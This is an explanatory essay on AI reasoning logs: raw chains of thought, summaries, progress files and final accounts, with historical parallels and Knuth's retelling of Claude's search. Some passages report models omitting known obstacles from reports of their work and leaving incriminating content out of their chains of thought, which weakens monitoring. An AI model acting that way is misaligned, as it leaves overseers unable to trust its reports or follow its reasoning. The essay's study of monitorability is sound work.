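# AI reasoning logs as a record of how a model reached its answer, and the case for keeping the failed attempts

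## What a reasoning log is and where it can be edited

A reasoning log is any record of the intermediate work an AI model does to reach a result. It can be the notes the model generates before it answers, a file where it tracks its progress on a long task, or a transcript of the commands it runs. Such logs became common with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long working notes before they reply. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

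People read these logs because an answer alone doesn't show which other approaches the model tried or where it made a mistake. Developers also read them to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring the logs can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the original logs from customers and offer a shortened version, which can easily leave out failed attempts.

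### How a model writes before it answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the user's question and what the model has already written. A reasoning model writes out its working before it begins the answer. This working is called the chain of thought, and the model can draw on it while producing the answer.

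The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that a model writes its reasoning and its answer as ordinary text in a single response, with a marker at the start of each part. A separate program then separates the two for display.

*Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The notes begin with 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, followed by 462 = 3 × 147 + 21 and then 147 = 7 × 21, so the answer is 21. Each line after the first uses the remainder from the line above, so once 147 is in the text, the next division is easy. Without the notes, the model would have to do the whole calculation correctly in one pass.

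The lines help the model reach a right answer, and they can do that without being a complete or accurate description of its computation. Much of that computation happens inside the network and never becomes text. A teacher might write the same lines on a board, so a reader will naturally take them for an account of how the model got to 21, and they may well be one. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model as one that "thinks out loud" and so puts part of its computation into words. The paper presents a tool for displaying such notes and does not claim that they accurately describe the underlying process.

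### Four records of one piece of work

Suppose the treasurer of a club asks an agent (a model that can open files and run commands) why her ledger for the month stands £90 above the bank's figure. The agent goes down two false paths before it finds the fault. A false path is an approach the model tried and gave up, whether or not it was later useful. The raw chain of thought might run like this:

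> Ledger 90 over bank. Same item entered twice? Look for a 90... no 90 anywhere. Not that. Wrong sign? A 45 refund booked as income would put it out by 90. Refund of 45 on the 12th, that's it. Wait, no, it's in as minus 45, that's right. Hmm. 45, 90, both multiples of 9. Swapped digits always give a multiple of 9. Hundreds and tens, one apart. 19th: ledger 320, bank 230. Yes.

A raw log is the model's text with nothing cut, reordered or reworded. It's awkward to read, but it lets the treasurer see that the model briefly mistook the £45 refund for the answer. She can also see that this mistake seems to have led to the solution, because the number 45 prompted the model to consider multiples of nine.

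A reasoning summary is a shorter text, usually written by another model, that stands in for the raw chain of thought:

> I compared the ledger with the bank statement and considered a duplicate entry and a refund with the wrong sign. I then found a deposit on the 19th with two digits swapped.

This version still names both false paths but doesn't describe them. It omits the premature "that's it" and any link between the refund and the swapped digits. A treasurer could not learn the trick from it to use next month.

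A progress file consists of notes that the model is told to write to a file after each step of a long task:

> Step 1. I searched for a duplicate £90 entry and found none.
> Step 2. I checked the sign of the £45 refund of the 12th, and it was correct.
> Step 3. The deposit of the 19th was £320 in the ledger but £230 at the bank. The digits were swapped, and I corrected them.

Someone taking over the job would probably want this version, since it gives the result of each check. Another advantage is that the model wrote step 1 before it knew how the search would end, so it couldn't trim that entry to fit the ending unless it went back and rewrote the file. The file doesn't show how the model got from step 2 to step 3.

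Then there is the account the model writes once the work is finished:

> The ledger was £90 too high because someone typed the deposit of the 19th as £320 instead of £230. A difference divisible by 9 often points to swapped digits, so I looked for a transposed entry.

Everything it says about the ledger is correct, and it's the best of the four for a treasurer who only wants her books to balance. But it misleads as a history of the search, because it leaves out both false paths and puts the rule about nines first, as if the search had started there. Real models also leave out difficulties in this way. The blogger thezvi's post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card for the two models (the safety report that accompanies a release), which describes both as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

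### Faithfulness and legibility

When OpenAI announced o1, it wrote that the chain of thought lets people "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". Willison (2024) reproduced the passage the same day in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Faithfulness is the degree to which a log states what actually determined the answer. Legibility is how easily a competent reader can follow it.

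A log can be legible or faithful without being both. Suppose the treasurer had mentioned in her request that she typed up the 19th late at night, and the model went straight to that line because of her remark. If it then wrote the neat paragraph about multiples of nine, its log would be legible but unfaithful, because it would omit the remark that determined the answer. Now suppose the model did use the multiples of nine, but its notes read "dup 90 n; r12 -45 ok; 9|90 swp h/t; d19 320/230 y". These notes would be faithful, but most people would give up trying to read them.

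Researchers test faithfulness by experiment, for instance by planting a hint and checking whether it appears in the notes, and they measure legibility by testing logs on readers. Keeping a log raw guarantees neither. If the model's notes left out the late-night remark, an exact copy will too.

### Five points at which a log stops being unedited

Editing can begin in training, before the model writes the log. If a developer rewards some kinds of notes over others, such as polite or tidy ones, the model will learn to write those, whatever else is going on in its computation. For this reason, OpenAI argued that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences into o1's chain of thought if monitoring was to work. Efforts to save computation can also indirectly reduce what a model writes down. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports on an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra,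 which found that newer models more often solve hard tasks without detailed written steps. The study links the loss of transparency to training methods, architecture and the wish to save computation, as well as to growing ability. A reader cannot detect this kind of editing because no fuller original exists to compare the log with.

Next, the model itself selects which of the things that bear on its answer go into the notes, and recent models have more control over that selection. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, to alter its chain of thought in specified ways. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases where the chain ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Those figures measure compliance with an instruction, so they don't show how often Astra leaves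 things out unprompted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, though it also violated safety and security restrictions less often overall. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as finding "empty or nearly empty" chains more often, which goes along with the model's ability to do tasks without verbalising them first. It also reports that OpenAI is confident that changes of architecture did not cause Astra's shift, which is hard to reconcile with the account in Inc. Russia. A blank log therefore need not be a sign of concealment, because the steps may never have taken the form of text, but in either case the reader can't see them.

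Once the notes exist, an automatic summary may replace them, partly because the notes can be very long. Felder and colleagues cite a small DeepSeek model that averaged over 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions. They object that simple summaries cut the link between a statement and the step it came from, so a reader who doubts a sentence can't check it. Summaries can also be mistaken for the original reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, gives a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. It runs to some seventy words in the first person and includes a thought about adding a hint of Parisian charm to the reply. Anthropic's three lines of division are also summary text, although they look like raw working. Anthropic has a different model write its summaries, and the model that did the thinking never receives them. Its system may also redact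 parts of the reasoning for safety reasons.

People edit logs as well. Abridgement means cutting or rewriting within one log, and an editor may have good reasons for it, such as length or privacy. OpenAI has published logs in edited form. But even a small cut can hide a mistake. If an editor deletes the four words "that's it. Wait, no" from the treasurer's raw log, the line still reads smoothly, but the model no longer appears to have made a mistake.

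Finally, someone can publish the logs of some attempts and not others, which is called run selection. Suppose the treasurer's agent ran five times, wrongly blamed the refund in four runs and found the swapped digits in one. If she published only the successful log, even in full, her readers would greatly overestimate how reliable the agent is.

The promise of a raw log rules out only summaries and abridgement, which change the text after the model has written it. Training may still have shaped what the model wrote, the model may have left things out, and the other four runs can still go unreported.

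### What developers have shown users

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought when it released the model on 12 September 2024. ChatGPT users saw a summary of the steps. Programmers who called the model from their own software through the API saw none of the reasoning, though they paid for its tokens. OpenAI's stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean keeping rivals from training their own models on the text, and he called the policy a big step backwards for anyone who needs to know how a model handled a prompt.

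The monitoring argument is stronger than he allowed. OpenAI wanted the model to be free to write anything in its notes, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. A company that shows raw notes to millions of people has a strong incentive to train the model to write presentable ones, and nobody could detect that kind of editing. On this view, hiding the notes from the public helps keep them a faithful record for the developer, but outsiders then have to take the developer's word for what they contain.

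For a while, other developers did the opposite and showed their models' reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 in January 2025 with its chain of thought displayed, and its documentation invited customers to "view, display, and distill" the text (to distill is to train another model on it). In the same month, Google told programmers in *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* that they could get that model's thoughts by changing one setting, and warned that the result could be quite verbose. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its full thinking, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. But by June 2025 Anthropic was returning only a summary of the Claude 4 models' thinking, which it said was to prevent misuse.

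Summaries have since become the rule among the large American developers. Anthropic now has no setting that returns the raw chain of thought, and its newer models return a summary only if the customer asks for one. The customer does receive the complete reasoning, but in encrypted form, to send back with the next request. Several Claude models might also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. According to its guide as of June 2026, OpenAI also withheld raw reasoning tokens and supplied summaries only on request. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* added another argument for secrecy, that protecting exact reasoning traces is a matter of cyber safety. Google, according to its September 2026 documentation, bills for the full thoughts but outputs only summaries.

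Raw text is still available from models outside this group, and from one inside it. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes how its V4 model returns the chain of thought in a separate field next to the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw text, and notes that the company's hosted models will not offer this for now.

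Progress notes are a partial exception. Several recent Claude models can write a short update before a tool call, telling the person watching what the model has found and what it will do next. The model can skip these updates, and Anthropic also returns them as summaries. But when an agent working on the customer's own machine writes a progress file, the model has to send the full text to the customer's program, which saves it. The file is therefore one of the few kinds of working notes that users of a closed model can read exactly as the model wrote them, although the model wrote them for a reader.

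## Earlier arguments for and against recording failed attempts

After the treasurer's agent found the swapped digits, it wrote a tidy paragraph structured much like a scientific paper. The paragraph states the finding and then gives a reason, as if the reason had come first. People were arguing about such accounts long before language models existed.

### Papers and proofs without the false starts

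In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a 1963 BBC talk, the biologist Peter Medawar argued that it is, because it "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work. He did not mean that scientists get their facts wrong. The results section of a typical biology paper presents a stream of facts as if the author had gathered them with no idea what they might show, and the author asks whether they mean anything only in the discussion. Medawar blamed this format on John Stuart Mill's view that general truths emerge from unprejudiced observation. He argued that nobody can work like that, because a scientist needs a hypothesis before she can decide which experiments to run and which observations matter. That hypothesis starts as a guess, which the format hides.

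Medawar wanted authors to put the discussion first and to admit that their hypotheses were guesses, but he didn't ask them to publish their failed experiments. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, interpret his main concern as being that the format of scientific papers gives a sanitized version of how scientists reach a conclusion.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted failed attempts to be written down. According to Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg in *Kneebone and Lakatos*, his *Proofs and Refutations* first appeared as a series of articles in 1963–64, and the logician G. T. Kneebone had taken a similar approach in the 1950s. In *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary teacher and his pupils discuss the conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for solids with flat faces, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube fits,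 since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat.

Then a pupil brings up a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One reaction, which Lakatos calls monster-barring, is to declare that the solid was never a proper polyhedron. A better one is to look for the step of the proof that fails. Here the first step fails, because removing an outer face leaves the inner cube closed, and a closed cube can't be stretched flat. So the class can restrict the theorem to "simple" polyhedra, meaning those that can be stretched flat after a face is removed.

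A textbook would start with the definition of a simple polyhedron, then give the theorem and the proof. A student could check every line and still not know why anyone would define such a thing. She would understand why after seeing the hollow cube. In *The deductivist versus the heuristic approach*, an appendix to the book that Cambridge put online in 2015, Lakatos complains that the textbook order "hides the struggle, hides the adventure". It also makes the theorem look infallible, because it leaves out the refuted versions.

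Lakatos reports two defences of the textbook order. Some mathematicians claim that they do discover things by deduction. Others admit that they don't, but think discovery is irrational and conclude that only a deductive presentation can be rational. Neither defence is very convincing. A better one, which doesn't depend on how discovery works, starts from Medawar's own claim that discovering an idea and testing it are separate acts. If so, whether to accept the theorem about simple polyhedra depends on its proof, however anyone came to think of it. A polished proof is also shorter, so a reader has fewer lines to check. Someone who wants to use the theorem needs only its conditions and conclusion, and may use the wrong version if she also has to read three abandoned ones.

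Lakatos's own book is also a carefully edited account. The classroom is fictional, and he left much of the real history to the footnotes. He kept the failures that changed the theorem and dropped the ones that led nowhere, so his book offers only limited support for keeping raw logs.

Mathematicians have recently asked for more than that, partly with AI in mind. *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog *Computational Complexity*, is by someone who has spent weeks on a proof and then written up only the last day's work. The author imagines fitting every mathematician with a camera so that machines could learn from failed ideas, but doubts that this would be enough, since most breakthroughs happen inside people's heads and mathematicians can rarely explain them.

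The mathematician Eduardo Sontag makes a fuller case in an essay prepared with an AI's help. A failed proof can show exactly which step in an argument is wrong, and a counterexample shows where a theorem can't be extended. But a mathematician may spend weeks finding out that a stronger version of a theorem is false and then leave this out of the paper, so that someone else repeats the work years later. Sontag would like AI systems to preserve the whole tree of their searches in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check each proof. Mathematicians could then look up whether anyone had tried to prove a theorem without one of its assumptions, and see why those attempts failed.

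Sontag doesn't want this archive to replace papers. He writes that a store of millions of correct statements and failed attempts would be "almost useless to a human being" without something to organize it. He learned a great deal from an advanced graduate course in which his colleague Héctor Sussmann often showed the natural approaches that don't work before giving the proof. But when Sontag tried this with undergraduates, some complained in their evaluations that he made lots of mistakes.

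Much of this applies to language models, and in one respect the case for keeping failures is stronger for them. A mathematician has to do extra work to record her dead ends, or else wear the camera. A reasoning model already writes many of its dead ends down, so they only need to be left undeleted. But what it writes is usually far from the precise counterexamples Sontag has in mind. Raw logs contain many comments of the kind he contrasts with them, such as "this approach didn't seem to work". When the treasurer's agent wrote "Not that" about the duplicate entry, it recorded that it had given up on the idea. It had looked only for a single item of £90, so it would have missed two duplicated items of £45. A reader who assumes that the model ruled out an idea it had only abandoned could end up worse informed than someone who never saw the log.

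### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Medawar and Lakatos assumed that a scientist could describe her own thinking if the format let her. Psychologists have been less sure. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that whether people can describe their thinking depends on when they report and what the experimenter asks for. They called a report concurrent if the person gives it while doing the task, and retrospective if she gives it afterward.

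Their argument rests on a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time, and she can put those into words. To report anything older, she has to retrieve it from long-term memory, which may fail or bring back something else. She can't report a step that never reached short-term memory. For example, if she multiplies 17 by 45 in her head, she briefly holds 315, which is 7 times 45, and can say it aloud. But when she adds 3 and 4, she gets 7 without any intermediate step to report.

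According to this model, thinking aloud gives a valid record under fairly strict conditions. The person should voice only what she is already attending to, and those thoughts should already be in words or be easy to put into words. The experimenter shouldn't ask for reasons, or for anything else she wouldn't normally notice. If she has practised the task until it's automatic, or if it takes all her attention, the report will have gaps. When the conditions hold, talking may slow her down, but it shouldn't change the course of her thinking.

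Ericsson and Simon cite a good deal of evidence for this. In an experiment by Karpf, 40 people who thought aloud did as well on a set of discrimination problems as 20 people who kept silent, though they took about 50% longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while searching for proofs in logic with 64 who searched silently. Both groups explored essentially the same routes, including the unsuccessful ones, with about the same frequency, which suggests that people don't tidy up their search when they have to talk through it. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, though, because other investigators had collected the silent group's data at a different university.

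Asking for reasons had a much larger effect. Gagné and Smith had people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs, and made some of them state a reason for every move. Those people found more efficient solutions and did much better on a harder version afterwards. The request seems to have made them think harder, so their reports don't show how people solve the puzzle when nobody asks for reasons.

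Later tests gave the theory less support. Thinking aloud changed people's accuracy in two of four tasks: simple addition and a choice between two gambles. Retrospective reports were worse, with a lot of forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that concurrent reports contained more material and gave more insight into the steps of a decision than retrospective ones.

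*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known case against trusting what people say about their own minds. One of its main pieces of evidence is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and people easily found solutions such as lengthening one cord. After each solution, Maier asked for a different one, until most people were stuck. He then walked around the room and casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other.

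Maier immediately asked participants how they had got the idea. A typical reply was "It just dawned on me." One psychology professor described a vision of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the swinging cord. Maier had also found that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, did not help. When he showed some people this useless hint before the useful one, they all credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

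Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour often don't consult a memory of what happened. They pick a plausible cause instead. For example, seeing a weight on a string seems a plausible source for the idea of tying a weight to a string. On this view, people are sometimes right, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

To test this, Nisbett and Bellows gave people a job applicant's file and varied five details in it, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. For their ratings of her intelligence, these reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects. But the guesses of other people, who had never seen the file and were asked what effect such details would have, correlated 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic or flexible she was,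 both groups were about equally inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Critics attacked both the study's statistics and the logic of the comparison. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also called Nisbett and Wilson's review selective, and argued that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect.

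Ericsson and Simon replied that most of the failures came from bad questions. In one study, an experimenter told a participant that he had taken more electric shock than average and asked why he supposed he had. The question invited him to theorize, since he had never compared himself with the other participants and had no such comparison to remember. In other studies, the experimenters asked too late. Ericsson and Simon also reread Maier's results. Everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps mentioned the hint, while those who didn't mention it said the solution came in a single step. Perhaps seeing the cord move led some people to the solution so directly that they forgot seeing it before they could report it. Ericsson and Simon don't discuss the useless hint, but it could fit their account, since they accept that people fill gaps in memory by inference.

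The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and often what intermediate results they have reached, which is what a concurrent report contains. But people can't reliably report why one thought led to another.

This evidence about people may not apply directly to reasoning logs. The chain of thought resembles a concurrent report, and the account that the treasurer's agent wrote at the end resembles a retrospective one. If models were like people, the evidence would be a good reason to prefer notes made during the work, and to trust them more about which steps the model tried than about why it tried them.

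But Ericsson and Simon's conditions depend on facts about human memory. They can infer what a person was attending to from what she says because, in their account, every deliberate step passes through a small memory store whose contents she can report. A language model has no comparable bottleneck that forces its reasoning into text. A model also writes notes because they improve its answers, whereas thinking aloud is supposed to leave a person's performance unchanged. Finally, training can shape a model's notes in ways that have no real counterpart in psychology experiments, where participants haven't been trained on thousands of rewarded examples of thinking aloud.

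Some smaller findings apply better to models. People who practise a task until it becomes automatic have less to report, and OpenAI has similarly found that newer models solve hard tasks with fewer written steps. Ericsson and Simon cite research in which people who described things for their own use wrote compactly, used private references, and had to do extra work to make themselves clear to others. Raw chains of thought are often hard to read in the same way. Ericsson and Simon also mention a creativity test in which people evaluated and censored their ideas more when they wrote them down than when they said them aloud. A model might do the same in a progress file, since it writes the file for someone to read, but the comparison is only suggestive.

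They also quote a rule of thumb from the psychologist Karl Duncker, that a record of someone thinking aloud is fairly reliable about what it contains and unreliable about what it leaves out. The second half of the rule is safe to apply to language models, but the first half needs to be tested on them experimentally.

### Expert systems that replayed their rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on bacterial infections. The program kept an accurate record of its reasoning, but computer scientists still found the record unsatisfying. MYCIN held several hundred if-then rules and worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, for example, it looked for rules whose conclusions named an organism, then tried to establish whether each rule's conditions held. If no other rule could settle a condition, it asked the doctor.

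Scott, Clancey and colleagues suggested in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts would be more likely to accept a program like MYCIN if it could explain its actions. MYCIN did this by replaying its rules. When it asked for a test result, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply, and "WHY" again to see the goal behind that rule. Typing "HOW" showed the rules that had led to a conclusion. MYCIN could also explain paths it hadn't taken. If a doctor asked why it hadn't considered streptococcus, it could find a rule that might have led it to do so and show which condition had failed.

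These traces were faithful because the rules on the screen were the rules that had produced the advice. No chain of thought is known to be faithful in this way. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, nevertheless found some of the rules baffling. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that within months he had written an essay on why one simple rule was so hard to understand. The rule kept MYCIN from recommending the antibiotic tetracycline for young children, because the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently. MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason, because nobody had put the reason into the program. Without knowing the reason, a doctor can't tell when breaking the rule makes sense, as it might for a child whose life is in danger.

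Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example. One MYCIN rule recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic, but didn't include the fact that the two reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. The system's designers had written its rules for efficiency, so the rules often left out mechanisms that experts know and novices need.

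Clancey also found that the rules hid the designers' strategy. One meningitis rule checked that the patient was over 17 and then whether the patient was an alcoholic. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking whether a small child drank, but in a trace it looks like one more piece of medical evidence.

William Swartout made much the same criticism in the early 1980s while working on a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. He argued that a program can describe what it does by translating its own code into English, but it can't justify those steps if the justification existed only in the programmer's head. His solution, a system called XPLAIN, generated the advice program automatically from a model of the medical facts and general principles, and it kept a record of how it had done so, including the reasons for the design. When the program reduced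 a dose because of high calcium, XPLAIN could then explain how calcium and digitalis together endanger the heart.

In their 1992 paper on reconstructive explanation, Michael Wick and William Thompson abandoned the record of a system's reasoning as the basis for explaining its conclusions. They observed that human experts seldom retrace their steps when they explain a conclusion. An expert who has worked out why a dam is failing may have started from scattered symptoms and followed several wrong ideas, but she will explain the failure as the end of a chain of causes. Wick and Thompson therefore separated the line of reasoning, by which a system reaches its conclusion, from the line of explanation, which it builds afterwards for the user. The explanation could draw on knowledge the system had not used to solve the problem, and the designer could decide how closely it had to follow the original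 reasoning.

The treasurer's final account is a reconstruction in Wick and Thompson's sense, since it gives her a clear rule but misrepresents the search. They accepted such inaccuracy in exchange for a clearer explanation. That trade is reasonable for a user who wants to understand the diagnosis, but poor for someone who wants to know whether the system reasons well. Clancey became more cautious about what explanations of rules achieve. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues had seen them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993, he was calling them "post-hoc design rationales", which help later readers see why someone wrote a rule but don't prove it right.

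A language model can usually supply, on request, the kind of reason Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules, since its training text is full of facts about tetracycline and teeth. But a fluent reason may have had nothing to do with the model's answer, and the model, unlike MYCIN, has no set of rules in which a reader could check.

### A record or an account for a reader

Which of the two is better depends on what the reader wants to do. The final account is enough for a treasurer who wants balanced books or a rule to use next month. But if she is deciding whether to let the agent correct ledgers unsupervised, the most useful words in any of the four versions are "that's it. Wait, no" in the raw log, which no one writing a helpful explanation for her would think to include.

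One reason to keep the raw log, even when few people will read it, is that someone can write an account from it later but nobody can recover it from an account. Ericsson and Simon similarly separated reporting from interpretation. They wanted participants to report what they were thinking and leave the theorizing to the experimenter, who could analyse the reports alongside other evidence. But their readers were specialists with time to study each transcript, unlike most users of a model. Sontag's proposal to keep a complete archive and add human exposition would serve both groups. Donald Knuth's account of how Claude tackled one of his problems is an early example of such exposition.

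Lakatos could leave out failed attempts that had no effect on the theorem, because his subject was how the theorem got its final form. A reader who wants to judge how reliable a method is needs to know about the useless attempts as well, since their number affects how impressive a success is. It may also be impossible to tell at the time which attempts were useless, as with the treasurer's refund.

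Keeping both versions also makes it possible to compare them. With MYCIN, an explanation that disagreed with the trace was wrong about what the program had done. With a language model, a disagreement shows only that at least one version is wrong or incomplete. If they agree, both may still omit the same thing.

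## What mathematicians learned from detailed logs

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved part of a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. The model kept a progress file as it worked. In *Claude’s Cycles*, Knuth (2026) used these notes to retell the search, including the dead ends, and then proved that the answer was right.

### The problem

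In a cube-shaped grid with m points along each edge, each point has three coordinates, i, j and k, which run from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way arrows lead out of each point, one for each coordinate. Following an arrow raises that coordinate by 1, or returns it to 0 if it was m − 1. For m = 3, the grid has 27 points and 81 arrows.

The task is to divide all the arrows among three tours, each of which visits every point exactly once and returns to its start (a Hamiltonian cycle). Knuth wanted a rule that works for every m above 2. He had solved m = 3 for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. Solutions therefore very probably existed for larger grids, but nobody had a general way to produce them.

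There are too many possibilities to try them all. There are six ways to divide the three arrows at a point among the three tours, so even the grid of 27 points allows 6²⁷ assignments, or about 10²¹. An assignment can also look correct at every point and still fail because one of the tours returns to its start before visiting all the points.

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words. He also told it to update a file called plan.md after every program it ran: "Do not start the next exploration until the previous one is documented here."

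### Thirty-one explorations

Claude began by restating the problem as choosing, at each point, which tour takes which arrow. It then tested linear and quadratic formulas in the coordinates for making that choice, but none worked. Its second exploration, a brute-force search of the smallest grid, was too slow.

In its third exploration, Claude worked in two dimensions. On a flat grid, a tour can go along a row, step up to the next row and repeat, and Claude found that the leftover arrows form a second tour. In exploration 4, it extended this pattern, which it called a serpentine, to three dimensions. That gave one tour, but neither exploration 4 nor 5 split the remaining arrows into two more. According to Knuth, the next nine explorations produced nothing promising.

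In exploration 15, Claude introduced what it called a fiber decomposition. This sorts the points into m layers, or fibers, according to the remainder when the sum of a point's three coordinates is divided by m. Every move raises one coordinate by 1, so every arrow leads from one layer to the next, and one can design the tours a layer at a time. Claude first tried letting the choice of moves depend only on the layer, which failed. But by exploration 18, it had written a program based on the layers that found a solution for m = 3 in a tenth of a second.

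In exploration 20, Claude used simulated annealing (SA), a random search that accepts some changes for the worse at first and fewer as it goes on. This worked for m = 4, and after larger runs Claude reported solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 in exploration 24. But each solution fitted only one size of grid. After exploration 25, Claude wrote, "SA can find solutions but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."

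Claude then wrote that it should stop thinking in layers. In exploration 27, it used the three-dimensional serpentine as the first tour and got the other two by rotating the roles of the coordinates. This came close to working. For every m from 3 to 9, each of the three was a proper tour, and they clashed at only 3(m − 1) points, which is 24 out of 729 for m = 9. Claude couldn't repair the clashes. In exploration 29, it showed that many of the plausible repairs were impossible and wrote that this "kills" the approach.

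In exploration 30, Claude went back to the annealing solution from exploration 20 and noticed that the choice of moves in each layer depended on just one coordinate, j in layer 0 and i in layers 1 and 2. In exploration 31, about an hour into the session, Claude turned this into a short Python program that gave valid tours for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers tested the program on every odd m up to 101, and it worked each time.

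The verdict after exploration 25 was a fair judgement of annealing, which never produced a general construction. But one of the solutions annealing had found contained the pattern Claude needed. Someone shortening the notes after exploration 29 could easily have cut exploration 20 as part of a failed line of work.

Similar reversals happened in other projects. In *Iteris* (2026), AI agents tried to prove a claim about a standard matrix method, QR factorization with column pivoting. The simple arguments they first tried on small cases didn't extend to larger ones. The way the proof failed showed what structure a counterexample would need, and the agents then built one. *SailSearch* (2026) describes an agent that gave up whole families of ideas after small unsuccessful tests. A person challenged its conclusions, a second agent proposed six new approaches, and one of those led to the final design.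 *SailSearch* reports eleven episodes like this, selected from session records and project history, so it doesn't show how often an abandoned idea turns out to be useful.

### What the final program leaves out

The finished program is only a few lines long. At each point it first works out the layer. In layer 0 it then checks whether j is m − 1, in the last layer whether i is 0, and in all other layers whether i is m − 1. The result determines which tour makes which move.

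A reader with only this program could still find out why it works, because Knuth proved it correct from the rule alone. He noticed, for example, that the first tour changes i only when s = 0 and j = m − 1, and he showed that it visits all m² points with one value of i before i changes. He also worked out, without needing the failed attempts, that exactly 760 solutions of this general type are valid for every odd m above 1, of which Claude had found one.

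That reader, however, would probably think Claude deduced the rule from the layers, when the crucial regularity came from the output of a random search. She also wouldn't learn about the near miss in exploration 27. Three rotated copies of a single tour would make a more elegant solution than the one Claude found, so a mathematician might well look for one and lose days to an approach Claude had already found reasons to abandon, which is the waste Sontag complained about.

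The published account would help her only a little, though. Knuth reports the conclusion of exploration 29 without the argument, so it's hard to tell which versions of the idea Claude ruled out.

A theorem in Park (2026), *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*, is an example of a more useful record of failure. Suppose the first tour always raises i, the second always raises j and the third always raises k. This produces many short loops, which one could try to join by repeatedly exchanging arrows between two of the tours, wherever the exchange leaves exactly one arrow of each tour entering and leaving every point. Park proves that no sequence of these exchanges works when m is even, because each one preserves a quantity that starts at +1 and would have to be −1 for three complete tours. Claude's notes on the even case, as Knuth describes them, contained solutions for three sizes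 of grid and no way to generalize them, so the next person can't learn from them what to avoid.

The log was much more useful for judging Claude than for understanding the theorem. Knuth was impressed that in exploration 3 Claude recognized the grid as a Cayley digraph, a well-known kind of graph from algebra. He concluded that Claude had found its solution "by deducing where to look". He could hardly have learned either from the program, since a lucky guess might also have produced it. But his conclusion assumes that the steps in Claude's notes led to one another, which only experiments can test.

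### Gaps in the record

Readers of the paper see what Knuth chose to quote. He gives specifics on roughly half of the 31 explorations and covers numbers 6 to 14 in a couple of sentences. He doesn't say whether every quotation comes from plan.md, and one, where Claude tells itself to stop thinking in fibers, sounds more like a chain of thought than a progress note.

Nor can readers go and look, since plan.md doesn't seem to be public. Knuth's twelve references include programs, proofs and a conversation with GPT-5.4 Pro, but not the file on which much of his story rests. (OpenAI has at least published an edited log of its model's work on another mathematical question, the unit distance problem.)

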